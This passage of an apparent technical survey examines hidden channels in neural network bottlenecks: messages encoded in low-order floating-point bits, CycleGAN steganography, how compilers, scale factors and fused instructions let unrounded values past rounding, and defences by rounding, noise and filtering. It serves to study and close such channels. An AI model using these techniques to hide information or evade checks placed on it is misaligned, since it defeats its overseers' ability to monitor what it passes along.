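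Low-order digits can also form patterns for ordinary reasons. In *Where Rounding Happens Matters*, Ke, Cai and Wang (2026) measured where values inside three language models fall between adjacent bfloat16 numbers just before rounding. Their statistic is 0 if every position is equally common and 1 if all values share one position. It was below 0.001 for typical outputs of matrix multiplications, but between 0.44 and 0.47 for the sums that add a layer's output to its input. This is probably because both terms of such a sum are already bfloat16 numbers, so the total often falls exactly on a bfloat16 number or halfway between two. A search for digits that don't look random would flag these ordinary sums. The decoder test avoids this mistake because the digits have to predict the blocked information.

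The same paper describes how compilation could invalidate the rounding test. Compilers often merge several operations into one, and the merged operation can pass an unrounded float32 value to the next step while storing only a bfloat16 copy. Ke and colleagues found this in compiled Qwen models, at the point where a layer's input is added to its output and the sum is normalised. A tester who inspects the stored copy counts seven mantissa bits and misses up to sixteen more that the normalisation step receives. It is safest to run these tests with compilation off, then check that the compiled version gives the same results.

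The design of some networks amplifies tiny differences. In a *mixture-of-experts* model, a routing step sends each token to a few of many sub-networks. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a small perturbation can change which sub-networks are selected. If two sub-networks are nearly tied, the last bit of a score can decide between them and change the output a lot. Rounding would then affect performance even if the low-order bits carried no hidden message.

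A decoder's failure to recover a message is weak evidence that there is none, because the code may be too hard for the decoder to learn. Suppose a sender encodes one secret bit in the last digits of 20 numbers, choosing the digits at random except that their sum is odd when the secret is 1 and even when it is 0. Any 19 of the digits give no information about the secret, and the gradients give almost no information about the rule. Training is unlikely to produce this particular code, since a receiver would find it just as hard to learn. But a sender and receiver trained together could develop another code that a new decoder, trained from scratch, fails to learn.

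The best safeguard against missing a hidden message is to plant a known one in the same digits and check that the decoder finds it. The size of the test set also limits how small a leak the test can detect. With 1,000 examples and a yes-or-no secret, a decoder that only guesses will sometimes reach 53% accuracy by luck. A real accuracy of 53% would mean a leak of less than 0.003 bits per example, which is negligible for most purposes but can add up if the same secret passes through the bottleneck thousands of times.

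### How much the last digits change on their own

A message in the last bits also has to survive unintended differences in the arithmetic. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) ran one prompt 1,000 times through a language model with 235 billion parameters, always taking the most probable token. In theory every answer should have been the same, but there were 80 different answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave the physicist Richard Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

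The engineers found that the order of addition depends on the *batch size*, the number of requests that the server processes together, which varies with demand. A common explanation is that the many cores of a graphics processor finish in an unpredictable order, but when the engineers repeated a matrix multiplication 1,000 times with a fixed batch size, they got identical bits each time. When they multiplied one row on its own and then as part of a batch of 2,048, the results differed by up to 1,669. The products in this test are as large as a million and mostly cancel, but the running total can reach about a billion, where the float32 spacing is 64. The difference is therefore about 26 spacings, close to the earlier estimate of 18 for a sum of 4,096 terms.

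A change in batch size could therefore wipe out a four-bit message in one coordinate. Such a message might work throughout training, where the batch size is usually fixed, but fail on a server where it varies with load. Running the same inputs at several batch sizes would add little work to the seven steps. Thinking Machines also wrote software that adds in the same order at every batch size, and with it all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, it took 42 seconds instead of 26. Its drawback for hidden channels is that it removes a natural disturbance that could otherwise destroy a last-bit message.

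How much of this variation reaches the output depends heavily on the number format. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran language models in twelve configurations, which combined two types of graphics processor, two processor counts and three batch sizes. The models again always chose the most probable token. On a set of math problems, over 90% of the answers from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B differed between configurations in bfloat16, compared with 2.2% in float32. On a harder set of 30 problems, the standard deviation of the model's accuracy across configurations was 9.15 percentage points in bfloat16, 5.74 in float16 and zero in float32.

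These figures exaggerate the size of the numerical differences, because one changed token can change the rest of an answer. An example from the paper gives a better idea of the size. In one configuration, the model gave the word "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another, it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so it produced a different word. The ratio between the two probabilities changed by a factor of about 1.133, or e^0.125. Because a model computes these probabilities by exponentiating raw scores, the gap between the two scores changed by about 0.125, which is the spacing between bfloat16 numbers from 16 to 32. A change in the last bit of one score would be enough to explain the different word.

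Last-bit changes can thus alter what a model writes even when those bits carry no hidden message. The effect also depends on near ties between the two most probable tokens. Yuan and colleagues found that the gap between these tokens was often very small in models trained to reason at length, which is why those models were the least reproducible.

### When the training software disagrees with itself

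Reinforcement learning amounts to a large-scale version of the second-machine test. A language model generates answers, a program scores them, and training raises the probability of the tokens in good answers. An *inference engine* generates the answers, and a *training engine* computes the gradients. The two engines use the same weights but round differently.

Qi and colleagues measured the resulting disagreement over whole answers. It grew quickly with answer length in bfloat16 and was about 24 times smaller in float16, although float16 numbers are only eight times as closely spaced. On problems chosen to be solvable by the model, a standard training method in bfloat16 peaked at 73% accuracy in one software package and 84% in another, then collapsed. In float16, it reached about 99%. Training in bfloat16 while generating answers in float32 also prevented the collapse, but generation took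 nearly three times as long.

Changing the floating-point format affects more than the disagreement between the training and inference engines. Zhong, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference*, isolated the disagreement by building an inference engine that matches the training engine bit for bit. With an ordinary inference engine, the average reward of a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model fell from 0.574 to 0.255 after step 280. With the matching engine, the reward kept rising and reached 0.753.

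Zhong and colleagues propose that the training process exploits numerical artefacts in the training engine. If they are right, this would be the closest a modern language model has come to learning to use its rounding errors. They checked which way token probabilities moved after each update and found that, in the first ten steps, 17.3% moved the wrong way with the ordinary engine and none did with the matching engine. But early updates are small, and random disagreement between two engines can easily reverse the sign of a small change. A better test would be to generate answers with the training engine's own arithmetic. If training had exploited that arithmetic, the model should do markedly better there than in the inference engine.

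If a network exploits its low-order bits, the numerical disagreement should also grow during training. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, separated the part caused by arithmetic from the part caused by generating answers with outdated weights. The arithmetic part stayed roughly constant, while the other part grew. However, they limited their runs to 40 steps to avoid collapse, and Qi and colleagues saw the disagreement grow in longer runs before those runs collapsed.

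Zhang, Li and colleagues argue in *Beyond Precision* (2026) that the mismatch is a failure of optimisation that depends on noisy gradients and on how the model changes during training. They suppressed it by adjusting the learning rate when answers suddenly became longer. If the mismatch grows before a collapse, that might therefore only mean that the weights have moved to a region where rounding matters more. None of these experiments shows that the model has learned to use particular digits.

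The size of the disagreement is also a poor guide to its effect. Ke and colleagues trained four Qwen models that all collapsed with the default bfloat16 software. Keeping float32 values inside the training engine's step for encoding token positions prevented the collapse in every case. In the three models where they measured the disagreement at fixed weights, this change reduced it by only 3.4% to 22.1%. A test of whether rounding matters should therefore vary where the network rounds as well as how many digits it keeps.

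### Rounding and the favoured coordinates of transformers

Each layer of a transformer reads from and adds to a shared vector called the *residual stream*. In large language models, a few coordinates of this vector take values up to 20 times larger than any other. This unexplained pattern looked as though it might come from floating-point precision. In exact arithmetic, rotating the vector and adjusting the surrounding matrices to match would not change the model's output, so no coordinate should be special.

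In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) tested whether rounding was responsible for unusually large coordinates. They credit Neel Nanda and Alex Silverstein with the idea that adding large and small numbers loses digits, so a model might do better to keep large and small features in separate coordinates. In their 200-million-parameter model, a typical layer had 20 to 60 unusually large coordinates out of 1,280. They measured how uneven the coordinates were by kurtosis, which is 3 for normally distributed values and higher when extreme values are common.

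They first replaced the model's normalisation step with one that treats all directions alike. The large coordinates remained, which ruled out the original normalisation as the cause. They then applied a random rotation to the trained model's residual stream and adjusted the matrices to compensate. The loss changed by less than it varies between training runs with different random starts. A rotation changes the rounding error in every coordinate, so this is also a rough test of whether a model needs its low-order bits. This model evidently didn't need them to predict ordinary text, although an average over ordinary text could miss a message that matters only occasionally.

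Rounding could still have affected the gradients during training, so Elhage and colleagues also trained new models with fixed random rotations built in. In one model, every layer used the same rotation to read from and write to the residual stream. It performed as well as the original and the kurtosis of the residual stream fell to almost exactly 3, but the extreme values reappeared in the coordinates the layers computed in. In another model, every read and write had its own rotation, and the extreme values almost vanished with no loss of performance. If the model had needed special coordinates to limit rounding errors, the rotations should have made it perform worse.

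Elhage and colleagues considered this strong but not conclusive evidence against the precision hypothesis. They suspected the Adam optimiser instead, because its rescaling treats the coordinate axes differently from other directions. Later experiments support this explanation. A language model with 12 million parameters developed favoured coordinates when trained with Adam but not with plain gradient descent. In models of up to seven billion parameters, optimisers that don't rescale each weight separately greatly reduced the extreme values.

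## Closing the channel by rounding or lower precision

If a bottleneck carries unintended information, the simplest remedy is to round the numbers in it. Rounding usually destroys a message encoded in differences much smaller than the rounding step, as long as the network wasn't trained with rounding. A network trained with rounding can learn to encode the message in differences large enough to survive it. In both cases, rounding guarantees only an upper limit on how much information can get through, set by the number of states that remain after rounding.

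### Equal steps and shrinking steps

A *fixed grid* allows only the multiples of one step, such as 1/128, so its steps are equally wide everywhere. The steps of a floating-point format shrink as the numbers get smaller. The difference matters most for small numbers:

| Before rounding | Fixed grid with steps of 1/128 | bfloat16 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 + 2⁻¹⁰ | 1 | 1 |
| 2⁻¹⁰ | 0 | 2⁻¹⁰ |
| 1.3125 × 2⁻¹⁰ | 0 | 1.3125 × 2⁻¹⁰ |
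| 128.4 | 128.3984375 | 128 |

Both methods erase the 2⁻¹⁰ in the first row, where it is added to a much larger number. PyTorch's *precision tutorial* demonstrates the effect with 1.00390625, or 1 + 2⁻⁸, whose last binary digit is one place beyond what bfloat16 can store. When 2⁻¹⁰ is a coordinate's entire value, the fixed grid still removes it, but bfloat16 stores it exactly and has seven binary digits left for more data. A sender could write a four-bit secret k as (1 + k/16) × 2⁻¹⁰, and all sixteen values would survive the cast to bfloat16, even though they are all below 0.002.

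The receiver has to amplify a value this small, which some layers in ordinary networks can do. *Batch normalisation* subtracts each coordinate's mean over many examples and divides by its standard deviation. If a coordinate is 2⁻¹⁰ for one value of a secret bit and −2⁻¹⁰ for the other, batch normalisation with PyTorch's default settings multiplies it by about 300, giving roughly ±0.3, the size of an ordinary activation. Layer normalisation works across the coordinates of a single vector, so it amplifies a small coordinate this way only if the others are small too.

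Casting to a shorter format removes a small number that was added to a large one, but not a small number stored in its own coordinate. Bfloat16 has the same exponent range as float32, so a number stored this way disappears only below about 2⁻¹²⁶, where Google Cloud's TPU chips flush it to zero. Float16 has a narrower range, so numbers lose digits below 2⁻¹⁴ and become zero at or below 2⁻²⁵.

Between −1 and 1, bfloat16 has about 32,000 values, or nearly 15 bits. An evenly spaced grid that uses bfloat16's spacing just below 1 has only 513 values in that range, or about 9 bits.

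A fixed grid needs a limited range as well, because a sender that can use arbitrarily large multiples of the step has unlimited states. Mentzer, Minnen and colleagues (2023), in *Finite Scalar Quantization*, impose the limit before rounding. For an odd number of levels L, their simplest version is

ẑ = round(⌊L/2⌋ tanh z),

where ⌊L/2⌋ is half of L, rounded down. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, L = 5 gives the values −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. A vector of d such numbers has Lᵈ states, however large z becomes.

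### A faint image signal and eight-bit rounding

Storing CycleGAN's street maps as ordinary images, with 256 levels per colour, would probably not remove the hidden photograph. This conclusion rests on a calculation, because Chu and colleagues report a test of JPEG compression but none of rounding alone. Rounding to 256 levels moves each value by at most half a level. If the errors are spread evenly, their root-mean-square size is 0.29 of a level. The noise that ruined the reconstruction had a standard deviation of about three levels, about ten times the rounding error.

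However, three levels is the strength of the noise that ruins the reconstruction, and Chu and colleagues did not measure the size of the hidden signal. If the signal were only a fraction of a level, rounding would distort it more but might not erase it. A shift of 0.1 of a level changes the rounded value of about one pixel in ten by a whole level if the visible values are scattered between grid points. In a perfectly flat area, rounding could remove the same shift from every pixel.

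To produce a typical rounding error of three levels, the rounding steps would have to be about ten levels wide, leaving about 25 brightness values per colour. Rounding this coarsely might well break a system that has already been trained. But a colour image of 256 × 256 pixels could still carry up to about 913,000 bits, so a system trained with this rounding would have plenty of room for a new code.

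Bashkirova, Usman and Saenko (2019), in *Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs*, rounded much more coarsely. They trained CycleGAN and similar systems to turn video-game frames into maps in which each colour stands for a class, such as road or building. In one example, the map labelled a car as part building and part tree, yet the receiver restored the car. To test how much the receiver relied on faint variations in colour, they changed every pixel to the nearest class colour and ran the receiver again. Ordinary CycleGAN relied less on the visible map than a version with an extra discriminator, which still hid road markings.

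This rounding was used to test finished networks. If it were a permanent part of training, a sender could still encode data in the choice of palette colour at each pixel. With 16 colours, a 256 × 256 map could hold up to 262,144 bits, for example in scattered pixels of the wrong colour.

### Rounding a finished network and rounding during training

When a designer rounds the bottleneck of a trained network, the sender still produces the code that the receiver was trained to decode. Communication fails if that code relies on differences smaller than the rounding step. Continued training could repair it, but ordinary backpropagation passes no gradient from the receiver's error to the sender, because the derivative of a rounding function is zero between its jumps.

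Engineers avoid this with the straight-through estimator, which Murphy's plus64 network also used. Mentzer and colleagues write it as

x + sg(round(x) − x).

Here sg stands for "stop gradient", which leaves a value unchanged but makes backpropagation treat it as a constant. In the forward pass, the two x's cancel and leave round(x). In the backward pass, the bracketed term is constant, so the derivative is 1. *Restructuring Vector Quantization with the Rotation Trick* (2024) describes the gradients as "bypassing vector quantization entirely".

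The two-number model from earlier shows how this reopens a channel. The sender writes z = v + εk, where v is a grid point and the secret k is 0 or 1. The receiver computes g(round(z) − v), and the loss is half the squared difference between this output and k. The grid has steps of 1/128, and the starting values are ε = 0 and g = 1.

When k is 1, the output is 0 and the error is −1. The straight-through derivative with respect to ε is also −1, so a learning rate of 0.001 raises ε by 0.001. The derivative with respect to g is zero because there is no signal to amplify yet. After four such examples, ε is 0.004, just over half a rounding step, and the rounded value jumps to v + 1/128. The receiver then gets a signal and g starts to grow, so rounding has only set a minimum size for the message.

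Leaving out the straight-through estimator does not close the channel either. The sender stops adapting to the receiver, but the receiver can still learn to read whatever the sender's output contains. In the odd-or-even digit experiment, the predictor did this with a frozen encoder.

In *Taming Reversible Halftoning via Predictive Luminance*, Lau, Xia and Wong (2023) deliberately hid colour information in *halftones*, pictures made only of black and white dots. They trained one network to turn a colour photograph into a halftone and another to restore the colours from the dots. A penalty for pixels that were neither black nor white left small deviations, because it hardly responded to pixels very close to 0 or 1. Saving the halftone with one bit per pixel removed those deviations and made the restored colours less accurate.

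Lau and colleagues rounded every pixel to 0 or 1 during training and used the straight-through estimator for the gradients. The sender had to encode the colour in the arrangement of the dots, which one-bit storage preserves. Many arrangements look the same shade of grey from a distance, so a viewer would not notice the message. A designer who adds rounding to close a channel and then retrains the network could likewise end up with a hidden message that survives the rounding.

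One bit per pixel limited the system. Encoding more colour spread the dots less evenly, which made the picture look worse. To reduce this problem, Lau and colleagues added a network that estimates brightness from the dots, so that only the colour had to be encoded. The number of states limits how much information can pass through the bottleneck, but a receiver can fill in a lot from what it has already learned about pictures.

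Other image systems have also been designed to withstand rounding. *IICNet* (2021), a general method for hiding one or more images in another and recovering them, has a rounding layer inside the network. *Tackling Ill-posedness of Reversible Image Conversion with Well-posed Invertible Network* (2025) describes a network for hiding colour in grey pictures that was designed to be robust to rounding and compression. So although JPEG compression defeated a finished CycleGAN, it might not defeat one that had compression applied during training.

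### Networks learn to fill the states that remain

Networks with a rounded bottleneck are common in image and audio generation, and their designers usually want them to use as many states as possible. In *vector quantization* (VQ), the network keeps a list of vectors, called a codebook, and replaces each vector from the sender with the nearest entry, or *codeword*. The straight-through estimator copies the gradient from the codeword to the sender's vector. *Straightening Out the Straight-Through Estimator* (2023) explains that training includes a penalty that pulls the two together because the copied gradient is a good approximation only if they are close.

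Finite scalar quantization (FSQ), the tanh-and-round method of Mentzer and colleagues, replaces the learned codebook with a fixed grid. They compared FSQ with a learned codebook in an image generator and in a model that estimates the distance to each point in a photograph. The table gives the share of codewords used.

| System | Codewords available | Share used |
|---|---|---|
| Image generation, FSQ | 1,000 | 100% |
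| Image generation, VQ | 1,024 | 81% |
| Distance estimation, FSQ | 4,375 | 99% |
| Distance estimation, VQ with codeword splitting | 4,096 | 99% |
| Distance estimation, VQ without splitting | 4,096 | 0.78% |

Codeword splitting replaces unused codewords during training with slightly altered copies of popular ones. Without it, the network used only about 32 codewords, or 5 bits' worth instead of 12. In a separate comparison, VQ used less than half of any codebook with more than 2,048 entries, while FSQ used more than 32,000 of the roughly 64,000 codewords in the largest codebook.

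A codeword counts as used if it occurs even once in the test images. This is a weak test, because each image in the generation experiment consists of 256 codewords, so 50,000 test images contain 12.8 million. FSQ's reconstructions kept improving as the codebook grew, which is better evidence that the networks use the states. Mentzer and colleagues explain that the gradients push the sender to spread information over more grid points because this lowers the reconstruction error. CycleGAN's cycle-consistency loss rewards the same thing. A designer should therefore assume that a trained network will use every state it has. VQ's poor use of large codebooks doesn't provide protection, because a standard training trick corrects it.

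The number of states also limits how often the receiver can guess the secret. Suppose the secret is one of S equally likely values, the bottleneck has M states, and the receiver has no other information about the secret. Each state can lead to only one best guess, so the receiver can guess at most M of the S values correctly, and its success rate is at most M/S. This holds for any sender, receiver and kind of training.

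Suppose a speech model is meant to hide which of 1,000 people is speaking. If its bottleneck is eight yes-or-no values, it has 256 states, so the receiver can name the speaker at most 25.6% of the time. But if the same recording passes through the bottleneck twice, there are 65,536 possible combinations, and the bound no longer rules out perfect identification. In the FSQ experiment, the 256 codewords per image can hold about 2,550 bits. That limit rules out an exact copy of a detailed photograph but leaves room for a name or a label.

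Rounding also adds a nonlinearity, as in the exclusive-or example, which matters if the designer relied on the sender or receiver having only linear layers. The practical effect may be small, since the plus64 network gained at most a few points of accuracy from its rounding. But a fixed grid at the bottleneck creates larger and more regular steps than ordinary floating-point error does, and the network can learn to use them.

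### Hard concepts

The coarsest rounding that can still carry information reduces each value to a yes or no. Havasi and colleagues (2022) applied this to concept bottleneck models by letting the label predictor see only yes-or-no concept predictions, so k concepts can pass at most k bits. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes this approach as an improvised information bottleneck.

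Rounding the probabilities removes the information in their exact values, which is why accuracy fell to near 0.5 in the earlier experiment whose concepts were irrelevant to the label. Accuracy can drop a lot (by 15 points on one of Mahinpei and colleagues' synthetic datasets), but much of the drop comes from removing the leak. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* notes that real concept lists seldom determine the label completely, so leakage can usually improve label prediction during training.

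Hard concepts can still leak in principle. In Mahinpei and colleagues' task, the label is positive when at least two of x, y and z are positive, and only x and y have concepts. A predictor given the true hard concepts can be at most 75% accurate. But a jointly trained encoder could output the label in place of the first concept. The predictor would then always be right, the second concept would still be perfectly accurate, and the first would be correct 75% of the time, because the label agrees with the sign of x that often.

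Two bits are enough to carry a one-bit label. A bird classifier with 100 hard concepts has far more capacity than it needs, since fewer than 8 bits can identify one of 200 species. Unless a concept is ambiguous, a hard score can leak only by giving some wrong answers, which at least makes the leak visible in the concept accuracy. Soft scores can leak while their concept accuracy stays close to perfect.

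A stricter remedy also trains the encoder and predictor separately. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) credits Margeloiu and colleagues (2021) with recommending that designers train the encoder only on concepts and the predictor only on the true concept labels. Training then does not reward the encoder for writing anything else, and the predictor cannot learn from the encoder's mistakes. Accuracy is lower, because the two networks cannot adapt to each other.

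Havasi and colleagues tried to recover some of that accuracy in two ways. They predicted the concepts in sequence, each using the hard answers before it, so that the model could represent correlations between concepts. They also added a hard side channel, a few extra yes-or-no values without assigned meanings, to carry information that the concepts miss. This design makes sense for explanation, since the extra information at least has a known place, but for someone trying to block information, each value in the side channel is one more bit that can get through.

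Repeated predictions can also increase the amount of information that hard concepts carry. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* combines hard concepts with Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the encoder several times with different random units switched off. This improved accuracy on data with ambiguous concepts. Accuracy stayed near 0.5 where the concepts were irrelevant, so the experiment found no leak. But if a predictor can use the results of ten runs, each concept provides up to ten yes-or-no answers, and their average can be close to the original probability.

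### How unrounded values get past the rounding

The bound applies only if everything the receiver gets has been rounded. The most obvious way this fails is that unrounded values reach the receiver by a second path, such as the *skip connections* in many networks, which add a layer's input to its output. If the program rounds only the layer's output before the addition, the sum still contains the unrounded input.

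Some designs include a bypass on purpose. Mentzer and colleagues tested one system that divides a photograph into labelled regions and gives the photograph to both the sender and the receiver. Without the photograph, the quality score fell from about 43 to about 40 with either kind of rounding. The number of codewords limits only the information that the codewords add to what the receiver already gets from the photograph.

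A *scale factor* can defeat a fixed grid more subtly. To round a block of numbers to 8-bit integers, software often divides the block by its largest value, rounds, and stores that value separately so that the receiver can undo the division. With one float32 scale for every 32 numbers, a vector of 4,096 numbers has 128 scales, which can add as many as 4,096 bits to the count. The scale also makes the rounding steps shrink with the numbers, as they do in floating point, so a block of values around 2⁻¹⁰ keeps nearly all its detail. A fixed grid needs a scale that the designer sets in advance for all inputs.

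Software may also use more precision than the designer expects. According to a note on PyTorch's precision rules by ezyang (2026), the library generally computes sums in float32 even when the inputs have lower precision, although settings can change this for matrix multiplication. The extra precision does no harm if the program rounds the total before the receiver reads it. By default the output has the same format as the input, but a programmer can request a higher-precision one. PyTorch's automatic mixed precision lowers precision only for certain listed operations, such as matrix multiplication. A network that nominally runs in float16 can therefore have a float32 bottleneck.

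Compilers can remove rounding that the programmer wrote. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a case in the company's language models. The code computed next-token probabilities in bfloat16, but XLA, the compiler for Google's TPU chips, ran some operations in float32 for speed. The compiler setting `xla_allow_excess_precision` permits this by default. Two parts of the program then ranked different tokens as most probable, and the program sometimes excluded the most probable token from consideration. No one was trying to hide information, but in a bottleneck the same optimisation would let through sixteen low-order bits that the designer believed the program had removed.

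Merging operations can also remove rounding, as Ke and colleagues found in compiled Qwen models. The documentation of another compiler, *Explanation of Automatic Fusion Module Precision Consistency*, presents this as an advantage because the intermediate results are more precise. Losing the rounding is a problem only when it was meant to block information.

*FMAs (and softmax (and floating point)) considered harmful*, a post on the PyTorch developers' forum, shows how two copies of one value can differ in their low-order digits. A program computes a product twice, subtracts one copy from the other, and applies the exponential function. The result should be exactly 1, but the compiled program returned infinity. The post traces failures of this kind to *fused multiply-add*, an instruction that multiplies and adds with a single rounding at the end. One copy of the product is rounded before the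 subtraction, while the other keeps its low-order digits inside the instruction, so the difference is exactly the digits that rounding removed. A receiver with access to both copies of a bottleneck value could recover a last-bit message in the same way.

Programmers can make the rounding harder to skip. JAX, Google's numerical computing library, has an operator, `reduce_precision`, that rounds to a chosen number of exponent and significand bits. PyTorch has a compiler setting, `emulate_precision_casts`, that reproduces the intermediate rounding of the uncompiled program. PyTorch's *Enable emulate_precision_casts for mobilenetv2_100* reports that turning it on fixed an accuracy failure in float16 training. Both still produce floating-point grids. To get a fixed grid, the program can multiply by a constant, limit the range and convert the result to an integer type, which cannot store fractions.

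The designer can check any of these methods with pairs of bottleneck values that differ before rounding but should be identical after it. The compiled receiver is run on both values in each pair, with everything else, including the batch size, unchanged. If the outputs differ in even one bit, some unrounded information is getting through.

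## Closing the channel by adding noise

Random noise added to a bottleneck hides any difference much smaller than the noise, whichever digits carry it, so it is very effective against a last-bit message. If the designer adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.0001 to each of 4,096 numbers like the one in the four-bit example, the capacity formula gives a total of about 0.02 bits for the message. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 also hides the tiny coordinate that passed intact through a cast to bfloat16, and that coordinate could then carry less than a thousandth of a bit.

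Masking small signals takes much more noise, which begins to damage the visible content. A network trained with noise can also learn a stronger or more redundant code. In the studies below, noise during training often weakened hidden channels, but none shows that the noise was strong enough to rule them out.

### Training an image translator with noise

To make hiding less useful to CycleGAN, Bashkirova and colleagues added noise between the two generators during training. If F draws the map and G restores the photograph, as before, their noisy cycle loss is

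‖G(F(x) + Δ) − x‖₁,

where Δ is Gaussian noise with a mean of zero. If the hidden signal is about as weak as Δ, G can't read it reliably and F gains little by writing it.

They tested this on translating video-game driving frames into label maps and aerial photographs into street maps. In both cases the noise had a standard deviation of 0.06, or about 8 of the 256 grey levels. They chose the lowest level at which the reconstructions lost details that a map should not contain, such as road texture.

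They also tried a different defence, the *guess discriminator*. CycleGAN's ordinary discriminators never receive a real and a generated picture of the same scene, so they easily miss a faint signal. The guess discriminator receives a photograph and its reconstruction in random order and must identify the reconstruction, while the generators are trained to make it fail.

Two scores measure the result. *Reconstruction honesty* puts a number on their palette-rounding test by comparing the reconstruction error with and without the rounding:

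RH = average of ‖G(q(F(x))) − x‖ − ‖G(F(x)) − x‖,

where q is the rounding to palette colours. (The published formula has the matching map in place of x, evidently a slip.) If G relies only on the visible classes, q makes little difference and the score is close to zero. *Sensitivity to noise* measures how much the reconstruction changes when noise of size σ disturbs the map:

SN(σ) = average of MSE(G(F(x) + noise), G(F(x))),

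where MSE is the mean squared difference between pixels. The reported figure is the area under this curve from σ = 0 to σ = 0.2. Lower is better for both scores.

| Training method | Driving: honesty | Driving: sensitivity | Maps: honesty | Maps: sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CycleGAN | 27.4 | 447 | 21.8 | 251 |
| With noise | 9.2 | 94 | 12.3 | 222 |
| With guess discriminator | 11.4 | 213 | 7.5 | 235 |
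| With both | 6.1 | 151 | −0.45 | 238 |

The last row comes from the conference version of the paper, in which Bashkirova and colleagues also describe a driving frame that the system restored after training with noise. The road markings had shifted from their original position to where G would draw them from a real label map. G apparently generated the markings without their original position because it could no longer recover that position from the map.

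Noise also helped when the translation did not need to lose information. In a third dataset, the system replaced one computer-generated actor with another in the same pose, so each picture had one correct counterpart. Ordinary CycleGAN was still somewhat sensitive to noise, with a score of 6.5. Training with noise of about 13 grey levels reduced the score to 1.1 and the translation error from 32.5 to 22.2.

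Some of the defended systems also gave less weight to the cycle-consistency loss, which rewards hiding information, so the comparisons don't isolate the effect of the defences. For driving scenes, the loss's two weights were 10 and 10 in ordinary CycleGAN, 5 and 3 with noise, and 1.5 and 1 with the guess discriminator. Bashkirova and colleagues tried lower weights without a defence on these scenes, but report only that the translations became unreliable. In the maps experiment, the noise-trained system kept both weights at 10, so its drop from 21.8 to 12.3 is the clearest evidence that the noise itself helped.

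The evidence for the guess discriminator is weaker. The map is not one of its inputs, and a perfect reconstruction would fool it best, so its loss seems to reward hiding information much as the cycle-consistency loss does. On the maps, its weights were 1 and 2 instead of 10 and 10, which may explain part of the improvement.

### Reading the two scores

A score can be above zero even when no message remains. Rounding every pixel to a palette colour removes hidden signals, but it also removes the blended shades at the edge between a road and a building, which a receiver may legitimately use. The rounded maps also differ from the maps the receiver was trained on, particularly if those were always noisy. A receiver that is fragile but uses no hidden message would then reconstruct badly and get a positive score.

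Sensitivity also doesn't isolate the hidden signal, because noise of 0.2, about 26 grey levels, is enough to disturb the visible map as well. On the aerial photographs, training with noise nearly halved the honesty score but lowered sensitivity by only 12%, so most of that sensitivity probably came from something other than the hidden shades that palette rounding removes.

A low score doesn't prove that the channel is closed either. Another translation system in the study, UNIT, had an honesty score of only 6.4 on the driving scenes, but its sensitivity was 362 and its label maps were much less accurate than CycleGAN's. If a system already reconstructs photographs badly, rounding the map can't make the reconstructions much worse. The honesty score also wouldn't detect a message written in palette colours. The score of −0.45 for the combined defences therefore shows that the receiver no longer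 relied on off-palette shades, but it doesn't show that the receiver had stopped getting hidden information.

The noise still left ample capacity for such information. The driving system trained on crops of 128 × 128 pixels, which contain 49,152 colour values. If a hidden signal has an amplitude of three grey levels and the noise is about eight, the capacity formula allows about 5,000 bits per crop. The noise discouraged the code that CycleGAN normally learns, but a better code could have carried the information despite the noise.

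### Noise compared with rounding

In *Improving Performance of Semantic Segmentation CycleGANs by Noise Injection*, Löhdefink and Fingscheidt (2022) compared noise with coarse rounding in a system that labels street scenes. For each pixel, the sender produces 20 scores, one per class. They added noise to these scores or rounded them before the receiver reconstructed the photograph from them. They measured labelling accuracy by the average overlap between predicted and true regions, and reconstruction quality in decibels, where a drop of 3 dB means the squared error roughly doubles.

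| Disturbance during training | Overlap | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.4% | 25.37 dB |
| Rounding to 2 bits | 45.1% | 25.30 dB |
| Gaussian noise, best overlap | 42.1% | 24.96 dB |
| Gaussian noise, strongest | 39.5% | 18.74 dB |

With 2-bit rounding, the receiver restored the photographs almost as well as before, so it was probably still getting nearly the same information. The rounded scores could carry that much, since 20 scores of 2 bits for each of 512 × 256 pixels make about 5.2 million bits, while the original photograph, with 8 bits for each colour value, has only 3.1 million. This casts doubt on Löhdefink and Fingscheidt's assumption, based on the improved labelling, that rounding had removed the hidden signal.

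The strongest noise raised the squared error of reconstruction more than fourfold. That is better evidence that the channel was closing, but labelling did not improve. The overlap varied by about three points as the noise increased, with no clear pattern, which suggests that chance alone causes differences of that size.

Löhdefink and Fingscheidt meant to compare rounding and noise at equal strength and concluded that rounding works better. But their formula for setting the noise omits the number of classes. If their code followed this formula, the Gaussian noise was 20 times as powerful as the rounding error.

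### Denoising and filtering

Removing the hidden signal is an alternative to covering it with noise. Porav, Musat and Newman (2019), in *Reducing Steganography In Cycle-consistency GANs*, placed an image denoiser between the two generators of a system that turns daytime pictures into night-time ones. Because the hidden signal resembles camera noise, a network trained to clean up photographs should remove it. They report that the generated pictures became more useful for training other networks.

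A reviewer of the paper by Bashkirova and colleagues complained that it did not compare its defences with any other method. *Focus on Content not Noise* (Utz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) later made such a comparison on microscope images of cell nuclei. CycleGAN turned drawn masks, which marked the position of each nucleus, into realistic images and then back into masks. In one severe case, the image showed only one nucleus, yet the receiver restored nearly the whole original mask, including the other nuclei.

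Their own remedy was a frequency filter based on the discrete cosine transform, which JPEG also uses. The transform describes an image as a sum of patterns from coarse to fine, and they set the finest half to zero before the receiver computed the cycle-consistency loss. For comparison, they trained systems with a denoiser and with Gaussian noise, though they don't give its strength.

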